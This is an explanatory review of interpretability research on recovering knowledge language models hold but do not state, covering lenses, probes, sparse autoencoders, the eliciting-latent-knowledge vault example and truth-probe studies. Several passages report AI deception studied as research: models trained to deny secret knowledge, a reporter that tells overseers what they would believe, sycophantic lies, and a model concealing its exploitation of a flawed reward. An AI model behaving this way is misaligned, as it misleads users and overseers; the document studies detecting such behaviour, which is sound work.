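# Can interpretability recover knowledge a model has but cannot verbalize?

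## What it means to know something you cannot put into words

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what happens inside trained neural networks. Researchers hope to use it to recover latent knowledge, which is information a model holds internally but does not state, for whatever reason. People have such knowledge too. Any fluent English speaker says "a big red ball" and finds "a red big ball" odd, but few could state the rule about adjective order. Philosophers, following Michael Polanyi, call this kind of knowledge tacit, meaning that people show it in skilled performance but cannot fully state it.

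Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, found something close to this in Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet 4.5. They gave the model a passage whose next word had to be an adjective and asked it for that word. It answered with an adjective, "unacceptable". The researchers also used an instrument that lists the words an internal state disposes the model to say, and neither "adjective" nor "adj" appeared while the model read the passage. When they instead put a question about the next word's part of speech before the same passage, adjective-related words appeared at three places in it, and the model answered "adjective". Anthropic's short summary of the work, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), compares this kind of fluency to speaking grammatically all day without thinking about grammar.

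The comparison is imperfect, because the English speaker cannot state the rule even when asked, while the model named the part of speech as soon as someone asked. Much of the difficulty in this subject lies in telling these two situations apart, which requires some idea of what can be read inside a model.

### From text to activations to words

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The version of OpenAI's GPT-2 described in the blog post *interpreting GPT* (nostalgebraist, 2020) has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. It converts each input token into a list of 1,600 numbers, then passes the lists through 48 layers that each revise them. The list at each token position after a given layer is that position's activation at that layer.

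Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write one layer's revision like this:

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the activation after layer $\ell$. The attention term brings in information from other positions in the text. The MLP term comes from a small network inside the layer that processes each position separately and often retrieves stored facts. Its input is $h'_\ell$, the activation after the attention term is added. Because layers add to the activation rather than replacing it, what an early layer writes stays available to later ones unless something cancels it.

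After the last layer, the model multiplies the activation by a fixed table of numbers, the unembedding matrix $W_U$, to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities, the model picks a token, and the process repeats with that token added to the text. Each pass computes thousands of numbers at every position but produces only one token. Most of the computation therefore never appears in the text, though that alone does not make it knowledge.

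### Three ways to read an activation

A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that researchers train to predict some property of the input from an activation. Its formula is

$$\hat{y} = g(W h_\ell + b)$$

where the training sets the weights $W$ and the offset $b$ from labelled examples, and $g$ turns the resulting score into a prediction. For a yes-or-no property, $W$ is a single row of weights $w$, and $g$ can be the logistic function, which squeezes any score into a probability between 0 and 1.

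Suppose activations had two numbers instead of 1,600, and a researcher wanted to know whether the model registers tense. Two past-tense sentences give the activations (2, 1) and (4, 3), and two present-tense sentences give (1, 2) and (3, 4). No cutoff on either number alone separates the tenses, because past and present alternate when the sentences are sorted by either one. But a probe with $w = (1, -1)$ and $b = 0$ subtracts the second number from the first, which gives every past-tense sentence a score of +1 and every present-tense sentence a score of −1. The logistic function converts these scores to 0.73 and 0.27. The probe has found a direction in the plane. Researchers look for directions in real models too, because a single unit often responds to several unrelated things. Barez and colleagues regard the idea that concepts lie along straight directions as a useful approximation with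 known exceptions.

The logit lens needs no training. nostalgebraist noticed that one can apply the model's final step early, multiplying a middle layer's activation by $W_U$ as if it were the last layer's, and read off the likely words. After "We train GPT-3, an aut", the lens favours "oreceptor" in GPT-2's middle layers and "oregressive" in later ones. The readings usually start as nonsense, then become words that at least have the right part of speech or register, and end as a good guess. nostalgebraist warned from the start that the lens shows only some of the information in a layer. It assumes that middle layers arrange their information the way the last layer does, and that assumption fails in early layers. The Jacobian lens, used in the adjective experiment, refines the method to correct for this. It measures how a small change in a layer's activation alters the final activations at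 that position and later ones, averaged over a thousand prompts, so it also picks up words that the model might say further on.

With a probe, the researcher has to think of the property first. With either lens, the answer can only be a word in the vocabulary. A sparse autoencoder has neither restriction. It is a second network that learns to rewrite each activation $h$ as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary $D$, and its training minimises

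$$\|h - Dz\|^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$$

where $z$ holds the amount of each feature. The left-hand term punishes a bad reconstruction, and the other punishes using too much of too many features. In the two-number world, let the dictionary hold the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71). The activation (3, 3) is then either 3 units of (1, 0) plus 3 of (0, 1), a total of 6, or about 4.24 units of the diagonal alone. The penalty favours the diagonal, so the autoencoder reports one feature where a coordinate-by-coordinate reading gives two. The feature arrives without a name. Somebody, or another language model, looks at the texts on which it is strongest and proposes a label, and the label is only a guess at what those texts have in common. Training can also go wrong, so that features duplicate or absorb one another.

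### Why a model may be silent

Sometimes a model could put what it knows into words but has been trained not to. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd et al., 2025) describes models deliberately trained this way. One of them answers health and lifestyle questions as though the user were a woman, but denies having any idea of the user's gender when asked.

The adjective passage is different because nothing there discourages the model from answering, and it could say what it knows if asked differently. Gurnee and colleagues give a more striking example. They had the model continue text broken into lines of roughly equal width. It broke its own lines at about the right column, though no numbers appeared anywhere in the lens. When asked for the character count, it said 46, and numbers appeared in the lens at twenty positions. The researchers then altered the activations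 so that counts in the forties read as counts in the sixties. The model's answer changed to 65, but its line breaks did not move. The same information therefore reached the line breaks and the verbal answer by separate routes, and the model used the verbal route only when asked for the count.

Finally, there may be things a model has no way to say at all, though evidence for this is harder to get. The same researchers took concept vectors, directions in activation space that each stand for one concept, and split each vector into a part that the Jacobian lens could account for and a remainder. The lens's part carried only 6 to 7 per cent of the vector's variance. Swapping that part for another concept's put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials, while swapping the remainder, scaled to the same strength, did so in 5 per cent. This suggests that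 most of what the model holds about a concept does not feed into naming it. However, the experiment scored only naming, so the remainder might still affect what else the model says about the concept. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, a public review that Anthropic requested, reports a replication of the core claims on another model, Qwen 3.6 27B, but the reviewer expects the lens to miss concepts, particularly those with no single-token name, and to produce false positives.

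Failed questions also cannot prove that a model is unable to express something, because another question might have worked. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025), which measures what it calls hidden knowledge, found an intermediate case. For 9 per cent of its questions, the right answer never appeared in 1,000 attempts, although a score computed from the model's activations ranked it above every wrong answer. The answers were things like the name of an author or a record label, so the model did not lack the vocabulary, but in practice it did not say them.

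### Facts, concepts and procedures

It also matters whether the unverbalized knowledge is a fact or a concept. Once a method has recovered a fact, someone can look up whether it is true, but a concept is not the kind of thing that can be true or false. Barez and colleagues define a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information identifiable across contexts, and they add that it need not have a natural description in human language. Acquiring a concept means becoming able to recognise its instances, and a name helps but is not essential.

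The methods above are poor at reading procedures, which are ways of getting from an input to an output, like the adjective rule. Given the sum (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, Claude Opus 4.5 answers 49, and the Jacobian lens shows 21, then 42, then 49 rising to the top at successively later layers. This reveals the order in which the model works, but even recovering every intermediate number would not show how it adds 4 to 17. The same review separates the study of variables from the study of algorithms, and places the lens with variables.

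A language model may fail to state what it knows for several reasons, but a chess network fails only because it has no language output. It takes in a position and outputs preferences among moves and an estimate of who will win, so no rephrasing of a question can get a verbal answer from it. A version of the logit lens built for it would list moves. The remaining question is whether people can extract a concept from the network's activations and learn it themselves. Barez and colleagues describe concepts that matter to a network but fit no human category as still underexplored.

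### Four tests

A claim to have recovered what a model could not verbalize, that is, state in its own words when asked or when relevant, has to answer four questions:

1. Does the model fail to say it even under the best question?
2. Does the recovered information come from the model and not from the reader?
3. Does the model use it?
4. Can a person check it or apply it?

A model that denies knowing something when asked directly may still reveal it when prompted another way, so its denial is weak evidence that we need to examine its internals. Cywiński and colleagues got their best results with a black-box method, which uses only the model's inputs and outputs. They began the model's reply for it, with words like "My secret is:", and let it finish the sentence. Their white-box methods, which also read the model's internals through the logit lens and sparse autoencoders, helped less.

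The "reader" in the next test is whatever does the reading: a probe, a language model that describes activations, a person attaching labels. A capable reader can supply the answer itself. *Excess Separability* (2026), a paper on detecting test questions in training data, makes the point that a sufficiently expressive probe recovers any property computable from the input, whatever the model did with that input. The standard control is to train the same probe on labels assigned at random and subtract:

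$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real labels} - \text{accuracy on random labels}$$

If a probe scores 90 per cent on tense and 85 per cent on random labels, its score on tense mostly reflects its own capacity to fit patterns. Researchers want privileged information, which comes from the model's internals and which nobody could have got from the input text or their own knowledge. A null result from a linear probe is also hard to interpret, because the property may be stored in some other form or at another layer.

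Even real information may be idle. One way to find out is amnesic probing, which deletes the probe's direction from the activation and watches what the model then does:

$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h \cdot w}{\|w\|^2}\, w$$

In the toy example, this turns (2, 1) and (1, 2) into the same point, (1.5, 1.5), which removes the information about tense. If the model now gets verbs wrong, it was relying on that direction. If it doesn't, the test is inconclusive, because a second copy of the information may survive elsewhere. The other common intervention is swapping, which can show that a model uses a readable representation for one task but not another. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude passages in Spanish, and the word "Spanish" was readable in the lens at similar rates whatever the task. When they swapped it for "French", the model named the language as French and gave Victor Hugo as a famous author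 in it. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Reading the lens alone would have suggested that the word played a part in both tasks.

The last test concerns people. Checking a fact may require only a reference book, and with a secret-keeping model the experimenters already know the answer because they put it there. Testing a concept or a procedure takes more. Barez and colleagues suggest measuring how much better people predict a model's behaviour on new inputs with an explanation than without one. They warn that such studies are expensive, and that an explanation clear to an interpretability researcher may be opaque to an expert in the subject, or the reverse. For a chess network, nearly all the evidence has to come from this test, because the network has no words and so passes the best-question test trivially. The test is whether players who have studied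 the extracted concept find moves in new positions that they would otherwise have missed.

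## Probes that look for what a model takes to be true

Researchers can look up a recovered fact only if somebody has written it down. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) asked what to do when a model knows something that matters to people but that they have no independent way of finding out. The problem is still known by the name they gave it, often shortened to ELK, and much of the research on truth probes responds to it directly or indirectly.

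### The guarded diamond

Their example is a vault that protects a diamond. Its devices combine in ways too complicated for the owner to follow, so an AI system operates them. The core of the system is a predictor, which takes what a camera has shown so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People rate the predicted videos, and the system looks for actions whose video they would rate highly. Some of those actions protect the diamond, but others produce a video that looks the same by swapping the diamond for a fake or tampering with the camera.

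To predict that the camera would still show the diamond after a robber had taken it, the predictor must represent the tampering somewhere. Christiano and colleagues therefore want to attach a reporter, a second output that shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions about what is actually happening. People can supply correct answers only for plans simple enough for them to understand, so the natural strategy is to train the reporter on those and hope that it stays honest on the rest.

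Two quite different reporters would do equally well in that training. A direct translator converts the predictor's internal picture into human terms. If the predictor tracks what occupies each point in space, the translator finds the diamond's coordinates and reports whether they lie inside the vault. A human simulator takes only the actions and the predicted video, works out what a person watching would believe, and reports that belief. Suppose the question is whether the diamond is still on its pedestal:

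| What happens | Direct translator | Human simulator | Human viewer's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A robber takes it in full view | No | No | No |
| A robber leaves a perfect copy | No | Yes | Yes |

The honest reporter and the simulator give identical answers on the cases that viewers understand, so they have the same loss (the measure of error that training reduces), and training on those cases doesn't favour the honest one. Adding the perfect copy to the training set favours the simulator, because the viewer labels that case wrongly and only the simulator's answer matches the label.

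The rest of the report is a game between a builder, who proposes a training method, and a breaker, who looks for any coherent case in which it fails. The builder might have one person operate the vault and try to fool another, then train on the operator's labels. The breaker answers that a reporter could imitate an extremely thorough human who checks every software hole a person might think of. This reporter would match all the operator's labels and still miss an attack that relies on physics no human knows. The builder then gives people AI assistants to widen their understanding. The breaker answers that training a network may be a more efficient way to acquire some kinds of knowledge than any process people can follow, in which case the assistants would need far more resources than the system they are meant to check. Finally, the builder searches for whatever model of the world lets people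 predict best and has them adopt it. The breaker points out that this model may contain nothing that corresponds to "diamond".

Christiano and colleagues hold that a single counterexample, however unlikely, is enough to reject a proposal, because a method that works on human-level systems might fail soon afterwards with little warning. Experiments on existing models cannot meet this standard, but they can show whether a probe trained on cases people can check tends to track the truth or something that merely matches the truth in those cases.

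### Searching for truth without labels

If human labels are the problem, one option is to train a probe without them. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) looked for a direction in activation space consistent with the rule that a statement and its negation cannot both be true. They called this method contrast-consistent search (CCS).

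Take the question "Are cats mammals?" and write it out once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". These two texts, $x^+$ and $x^-$, form a contrast pair. Their activations $\phi(x^+)$ and $\phi(x^-)$ should differ in two main ways: the texts end in different words, and one of them is true. To remove the effect of the final word, CCS subtracts the average "Yes" activation $\mu^+$ from every "Yes" activation, and does the same for "No":

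$$\tilde\phi(x^+) = \phi(x^+) - \mu^+, \qquad \tilde\phi(x^-) = \phi(x^-) - \mu^-$$

A linear probe followed by the logistic function then turns each result into a probability of being true, $p^+$ or $p^-$. If the probe is reading truth, these should add up to 1, so the squared difference between $p^+$ and $1-p^-$ should be small. That requirement alone has an empty solution, which is to answer 0.5 to everything. A further term therefore penalises the smaller of the two probabilities, which pushes it towards zero. Training minimises the sum, averaged over all pairs:

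$$L = \left[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\right]^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

Suppose the probe gives 0.9 to "Are cats mammals? Yes" and 0.2 to "Are cats mammals? No". The consistency term is (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.01 and the confidence term is 0.2² = 0.04, so the loss is 0.05. Giving 0.5 to both would produce a loss of 0.25, and giving 0.9 to both would produce a loss of 0.64 + 0.81 = 1.45. CCS then averages $p^+$ and $1-p^-$ to get 0.85, which it classifies as "yes".

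If the numbers are reversed, so that "Yes" gets 0.2 and "No" gets 0.9, the loss is still 0.05, but the probe's output now implies that cats are not mammals. Training finds an axis but doesn't determine which end means true. Burns and colleagues scored each probe under both readings and kept the better score, so even a useless probe would get at least 50 per cent. They also described how one could in principle identify the true end without labels.

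The researchers tested six models on ten datasets, including film reviews, news topics and common-sense questions. Averaged over five of the models (the sixth had already trained on most of the datasets), CCS was right 71.2 per cent of the time. The models' own answers, adjusted for a tendency to favour one option, were right 67.2 per cent of the time, and a probe trained with labels reached 83.7 per cent. A CCS probe trained on one dataset often did about as well on others. The result that came closest to showing latent knowledge was from UnifiedQA. When the researchers put wrongly answered questions before the real one, the accuracy of the model's own answers fell from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, while that of CCS went from 82.1 to 83.8 per cent.

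The model seems to know better than it says, although the researchers report in a footnote that correctly answered questions in the same position affected models in much the same way. The unfamiliar format, rather than imitation of errors, may therefore explain the effect. They also found that a cruder method came close to CCS, at 70.1 per cent. It took the direction along which the differences between paired activations varied most, without requiring consistency. Critics soon questioned how much the consistency requirement contributed to CCS's results.

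### What else satisfies the loss

Very little, according to Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*. Their proof takes one line. Let $h$ be any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it contains an even number of letters, coded as 1 or 0. Define a probe by $p^+ = h$ and $p^- = 1 - h$. Its loss is

$$\left[h - (1 - (1 - h))\right]^2 + \min(h, 1-h)^2 = 0$$

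This probe gets a perfect score, though its answers are about spelling. A companion theorem, which uses a slightly corrected, symmetrical version of the loss, shows that for any CCS probe and any pattern of answers, another probe produces that pattern at the same loss. Reversing the answers in the cat example left the loss unchanged, and so would reversing only some of the pairs.

Both theorems concern probes that exist in principle. In practice, a linear probe may be unable to count letters, and which probe the training finds depends on what stands out in the activations. The researchers therefore added a conspicuous feature to prompts containing film reviews, ending each one with either "Banana" or "Shed" at random. On Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, the label-free methods then did no better than chance at telling good reviews from bad. Two methods simpler than CCS sorted the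 prompts by the added word instead, and so did CCS in a substantial number of its fifty runs, which differed only in their random starting point.

In a more realistic version, the prompt introduced Alice, an expert on reviews whom everyone copies, and gave her an opinion that the researchers chose at random. The probes predicted Alice's opinion regardless of the review. In another experiment, Alice answered questions correctly except those about companies, which she got wrong because she disliked capitalism. Nearly half of the CCS runs matched her wrong answers about companies, but the simpler methods mostly did not.

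Alice is a more serious problem than the bananas. A character's beliefs are as consistent under negation as the model's own, so adding more logical rules to the loss might not exclude them. Representations of what various people believe also help a model predict human writing, and the human simulator in the vault needs only one such representation. The evidence that the probes found Alice's *belief* is weaker because, as Farquhar and colleagues concede, the probe may have registered only whether the word "positive" or "negative" appeared twice or changed between her opinion and the final answer. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024), an attempt to repair CCS, attributes the weakness to the normalisation step. Subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference within the pairs, and the method then assumes that the next most prominent one is knowledge.

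In ordinary sentences, the word "not" plays the role of the final word, and the step can fail to remove even that. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, ran CCS on LLaMA 30b with plain statements paired with their negations. The loss was close to zero, but the accuracy was between 50 and 57 per cent. In two of the three layers they examined, the probe had only learned to detect negation. In the last layer, it gave plain sentences an average probability of 0.97 and negated ones 0.04.

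Training on labelled statements did not make the probes reliable. The same paper rebuilds a supervised method by Azaria and Mitchell, which trains a small non-linear network on statements that people have marked true or false. The network classified scientific facts from outside its training topics with 81 to 83 per cent accuracy. On negated facts, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to between 37 and 41 per cent. A score that far below chance means that the probe was detecting a real pattern, but one that does not reverse when negation changes whether a statement is true. Adding the original facts and negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated facts to only between 53 and 60 per cent.

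More varied training data might close that gap, but Levinstein and Herrmann doubt that it would solve the underlying problem, because researchers can train only on statements they can label with confidence. Among those statements, truth coincides with many other properties, such as "true and easily verified online" and "accepted by the scientific community". A probe could therefore learn to detect what the scientific community accepts instead of what is true, just as in the vault example it could learn what the viewer would believe.

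### Models that err for Bob

To see which property a probe has learned, researchers need a model whose output departs from the truth in a known way. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) built 96 such models by further training eight existing models on each of twelve tasks. They trained the models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to follow a faulty rule when it contained "Bob". Under Bob's rules, for instance, a sum counts as correct if its first digit is one too high, and whether a city is in the Northern hemisphere depends on its longitude.

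The researchers trained linear probes on Alice's prompts only. There, "the correct answer" and "what the model is about to say" are the same thing, so the training leaves it open which of them a probe will follow. Bob's prompts separate them. The measure of success was AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen true item above a randomly chosen false one; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. To see how much of the truth a probe had recovered, they placed its score between a floor, from a probe trained on Bob's answers, and a ceiling, from a probe trained on the truth in Alice's prompts:

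$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{\text{AUROC} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

The best method, a labelled probe on contrast pairs, recovered 89 per cent. At least in the middle layers, most probes matched the truth when it differed from the model's output. In later layers, they sometimes matched the output instead.

A harder test is closer to the vault example. The researchers trained probes only on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. The probes reached an AUROC of 0.79, against a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87, so the share recovered fell to 75 per cent. The truth was still almost as readable in Bob's prompts as in Alice's, since a probe trained on Bob's prompts with correct labels reached 0.862. The loss came from transferring probes trained on easy, truthful cases.

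CCS recovered 54 per cent on this test. When trained on all the data, including Bob's hard questions, it recovered only 15 per cent, a poor result for a method whose supposed advantage is that it can train on questions nobody can label. However, when a CCS probe worked well on Alice's easy questions, it nearly always worked well on Bob's hard ones too, whereas probes trained with labels were much less predictable.

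These results are encouraging, but the models are easier subjects than the vault. Anyone who wants the truth from a quirky model can put "Alice" in the prompt, so the knowledge fails the best-question test. The experiments tested whether probes could separate the truth from the model's own output, but not from what a human judge would believe. The faulty habit was also shallow, since most of the experiments trained only a small add-on to the network's weights. In a comparison that left out the largest model, training all of the weights lowered the best method's share on the harder test from 76 to 69 per cent.

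### Readable but not used

Bob's rule depends on longitude, so answering the hemisphere question as Bob does not appear to require the city's true hemisphere. Yet on the hard questions for that task, the best probe recovered 92 per cent of the gap, which suggests that the correct answer can be read from the model even when it gives a different one.

The model may not use the information a probe finds. Levinstein and Herrmann compare the probe to someone who forecasts share prices by asking an uncle who is always wrong and then reversing his tips. The forecasts are excellent and depend entirely on the uncle, but they are not the uncle's beliefs, since he invests according to his own opinions. Following the philosopher Jacqueline Harding, they hold that a pattern represents a property only if it carries information about the property, the system uses it, and it could misrepresent the property.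 Neuroscientists who train classifiers on brain scans have the same problem, because the brain may not use the information they decode.

A probe can beat every control baseline, such as the random-label comparison, and still read information the model does not use, because these controls check only how much the probe itself contributes to the result. In another such control, Mallen and colleagues drew ten million probes with random weights, used labels only to decide which end of each probe's scale meant true, and found that reasonably good probes are not rare.

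Interventions test that directly. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) looked for truth directions in Llama-3.3-70B, some specific to one kind of truth and some that worked for every kind, and then pushed the model's activations along each. Pushing along the specific directions made the model more confident in correct answers relative to incorrect ones. The general direction was the better classifier across subjects, but pushing along it slightly degraded the model's performance. The researchers conclude that the model encodes a general notion of truth that may not causally affect how truthful its output is.

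In the quirky models, too, the direction from the average false activation to the average true one influenced the output far more than the direction found by logistic regression, even though the difference of averages was a relatively poor classifier on its own training distribution. A researcher who picks probes by accuracy may therefore miss the direction that most influences the model's answer.

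The same concern applies to the vault, where a correlate of tampering that the predictor doesn't use might track tampering through every plan tried so far and then fail on a new one, while the predicted video looks as good as before. If the predictor relies on the representation, an error in it would spoil the prediction, so the failure would be easier to notice. This is a reason to prefer directions that hold up under intervention, though they may not mean the same thing in unfamiliar cases.

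### New subjects and harder questions

Studies from 2025 disagree about whether truth probes generalise to new tasks. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that probes trained on simple statements generalised well to logical variations of them and to short question answering, provided that the model was capable enough to have a consistent truth direction. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2025) found that probes failed when the new task differed markedly from the one they were trained on, and concluded that models have several "irreconcilable" geometries of truth. The findings conflict partly because Bao and colleagues started from statements put to a model, while Azizian and colleagues asked whether the model's own answers were correct.

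Ying and colleagues argue that a probe's failure to transfer does not show that a model represents different kinds of truth separately. They wrote statements that were true by definition, by observation, by logic, in fiction ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor") or in ethics. A probe trained on any one of these kinds worked well on the others, but did little better than chance on sycophantic lies (AUROC about 0.55). To collect those lies, the researchers asked the model science and mathematics questions, asked again with a user who claimed expertise and preferred a different answer, and kept the cases in which the model switched. A single linear probe trained on all the datasets together did well on all of them, so there was a general direction that training on one kind of statement had not found.

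They also found a better way to compare probes. The usual measure of whether two directions agree is the cosine of the angle between them, and Azizian and colleagues had cited the low similarity of their probes as an explanation for failed transfer. But activations vary along relatively few directions (fewer than 100 out of 8,192 in this data), and disagreement elsewhere has no effect on classification. Weighting the comparison by $\Sigma$, the covariance of the activations, removes that noise:

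$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}}$$

This quantity accounted for 98 per cent of the variation in how well probes transferred, compared with 56 per cent for the ordinary cosine. Probes that look unrelated by the ordinary cosine may therefore still be similar in the ways that affect transfer.

Probes for other kinds of truth detected sycophantic lies with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base model but only 0.62 in the chat version, which is worrying. Chat training, which teaches a model to please people, seems to make it represent sycophantic lies less like other falsehoods. Training probes jointly on sycophantic lies and other falsehoods fixes the detection, but only because the researchers could find and label examples of sycophantic lies. Someone trying to recover knowledge that a model can't verbalize has no such examples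 to label.

Even a perfect detector of false statements would miss some deception. *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) showed that some open models reliably mislead people without saying anything false.

Probes can also fail when statements become harder to check. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) graded true and false statements by the number of steps needed to check them. The easiest were of the form "The city of Paris is in France", while harder ones gave the number of German cities in a list of five or the result of a sum with two or three operations. In the middle layers of Llama-3.1-8B, a probe trained on statements about single cities also worked on negations and on two facts joined by "and", but it did much worse on counting. Training on a somewhat harder task hardly helped. A probe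 trained on lists of two cities scored 0.57 on lists of five, while one trained on lists of five scored 0.82. The model therefore held readable information about the longer lists, but along a different direction from the one found with the easier task.

The arithmetic results are harder to interpret. Probes trained on sums with two operations scored below 0.65 on sums with three, but in one prompt format even a probe trained on three operations reached only 0.59. The model may not have worked out the answer, leaving nothing to recover. Poulis and colleagues did not compare the probes with what the models could answer, and their harder statements were also longer.

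Their results by layer explain some of the older failures. In layers 4 to 10, a probe trained on plain statements got negated ones almost exactly backwards, but this problem was gone by the middle layers. Early layers seem to mix up truth with whether the sentence contains "not". That does not obviously explain the failures of the probes that Levinstein and Herrmann tested, which read the final layers of an older model. When the researchers put the question "Is the following correct?" before each statement, the truth directions for simple facts became almost perpendicular to those found without the question, and probes trained on two-operation arithmetic then transferred to simple facts with a score of 0.96. Asking the model to evaluate the statement appears to help, which fits the warning from Burns and colleagues that their method requires a model to be actively evaluating whether its input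 is true.

In the most recent test, *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026) had three small models answer trivia questions, then appended either "True" or "False" to each answer. The probe had to detect whether the appended word was correct. To reduce shortcuts, the researchers paired right and wrong answers with each word equally often, so neither an answer's length nor its style could predict the label by itself. Non-linear probes trained this way scored between 0.57 and 0.74 on two unfamiliar sets of questions, and shuffling the labels a thousand times showed that chance would rarely produce such scores. These probes outperformed conventional ones, trained to tell right answers from wrong ones, in five of six comparisons.

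However, the control is weaker than it looks. If right answers tend to be short, then "short and True" and "long and False" will usually be matches, and a non-linear probe can learn that combination without any access to what the model knows. A linear probe can learn it only if the model has already combined length with the True/False label. Bhandari and colleagues interpret the advantage of their non-linear probes as a sign that truth occupies more than one direction. They may be right, but some of that advantage could come from such shortcuts. The transfer to new datasets rules out only shortcuts specific to the trivia questions.

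As of the end of 2026, a probe can often detect something close to truth in simple statements on subjects it wasn't trained on. Nobody has shown that this works on questions people cannot check. When a probe fails to transfer, the most reliable fix is still to add labelled examples of the kind it failed on. Gekhman and colleagues' probes, which rank candidate answers, also learn from answers that researchers have already graded.

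Some researchers now train the model to report what it knows instead of reading its activations. Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, treat the translator and the simulator as an unsolved problem. During training, they told a model how easily its evaluator would accept a user's wrong sum, then described an evaluator stricter than any used in training. The model's rate of agreeing with wrong sums fell from 48 to 22 per cent on average, but the habit persisted in three of the nine runs. Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026), in *Split Personality Training*, gave a model a second, "honest" persona that reviews its answers. In a model trained to conceal its exploitation of a flawed reward, the persona judged 96 per cent of responses correctly. The persona's training data was labelled by another AI model, which could compare responses given under biased and neutral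 instructions. Like the operator of the vault, the labelling model had information that an ordinary viewer would lack, and it could label only the misbehaviour that this information exposed.

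## Facts a model ranks correctly inside but fails to state

A probe that judges one answer at a time can score well even when the model does not know the right answer. The model's uncertainty may show in its activations, and a probe that detects it will correctly reject many wrong answers. Gekhman and colleagues therefore defined knowledge by comparing different answers to the same question. By their definition, a model knows which company built a certain bus to the extent that a score computed from the model ranks the right company above plausible wrong ones.

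### Counting pairs

For a question $q$, let $A$ be the correct answers (there may be several, because "NYC" and "New York City" are both right) and $B$ the plausible incorrect ones. Given a scoring method $S$, the degree of knowledge $K$ is the share of correct-incorrect pairs that the method puts in the right order:

$$K(q, S) = \frac{\text{number of pairs } (a, b) \text{ with } S(q,a) > S(q,b)}{|A| \times |B|}$$

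where $a$ comes from $A$ and $b$ from $B$. The stricter measure $K^*$ is 1 when every pair is in the right order and 0 otherwise.

An external score uses only the probabilities that the model assigns to output tokens, while an internal score can also use its activations. A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if some internal score $T$ gives a higher average $K$ than every external score, by more than a margin $\Delta$ that allows for chance:

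$$\bar{K}(T) > \max_{S \text{ external}} \bar{K}(S) + \Delta$$

Gekhman and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B on about 1,700 questions each. The questions asked whom a person married, which company makes a product, which label represents a musician or who wrote a book. These are hard to guess because so many names are possible. Each model first gave its greedy answer, produced by taking the most likely token at every step. The researchers then sampled 1,000 more answers at random from the model's probabilities. Another language model graded the answers against a reference answer. On 64 per cent of questions, the reference answer was not among the samples, so the researchers added it by hand.

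The researchers computed three external scores. $P(a|q)$ is the probability that the model would write the answer, calculated as the product of its token probabilities. A length-adjusted version takes the $n$th root of this for an answer of $n$ tokens, so that long answers are not penalized for their length. For P(True), they showed the model a proposed answer, asked whether it was correct, and recorded the probability of the reply that meant "correct". The only internal score came from a linear probe on the model's activation after it read the question followed by the answer.

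One of the questions was "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. Gemma's scores for six candidate answers were:

| Answer | Correct? | $P(a \mid q)$ | Length-adjusted | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | ≈ 0 | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.110 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.873 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
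| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.114 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | ≈ 0 | 0.036 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | No | ≈ 0 | 0.041 | ≈ 0 | 0.002 |

Two correct answers and four incorrect ones make eight pairs. $P(a|q)$ ranks "Volvo" above every wrong answer except "BMW", and it ranks "Volvo Buses" above none of them, so $K$ is 3/8. Adjusting for length moves "BMW Group" just above "Volvo", which lowers $K$ to 2/8. P(True) ranks "Volvo Buses" above "BMW", "BMW engines" and Stellantis but ties it with "BMW Group", and a tie doesn't count. It ranks "Volvo" above only "BMW engines" and Stellantis, so $K$ is 5/8. The probe ranks all eight pairs correctly, so $K$ and $K^*$ are both 1.

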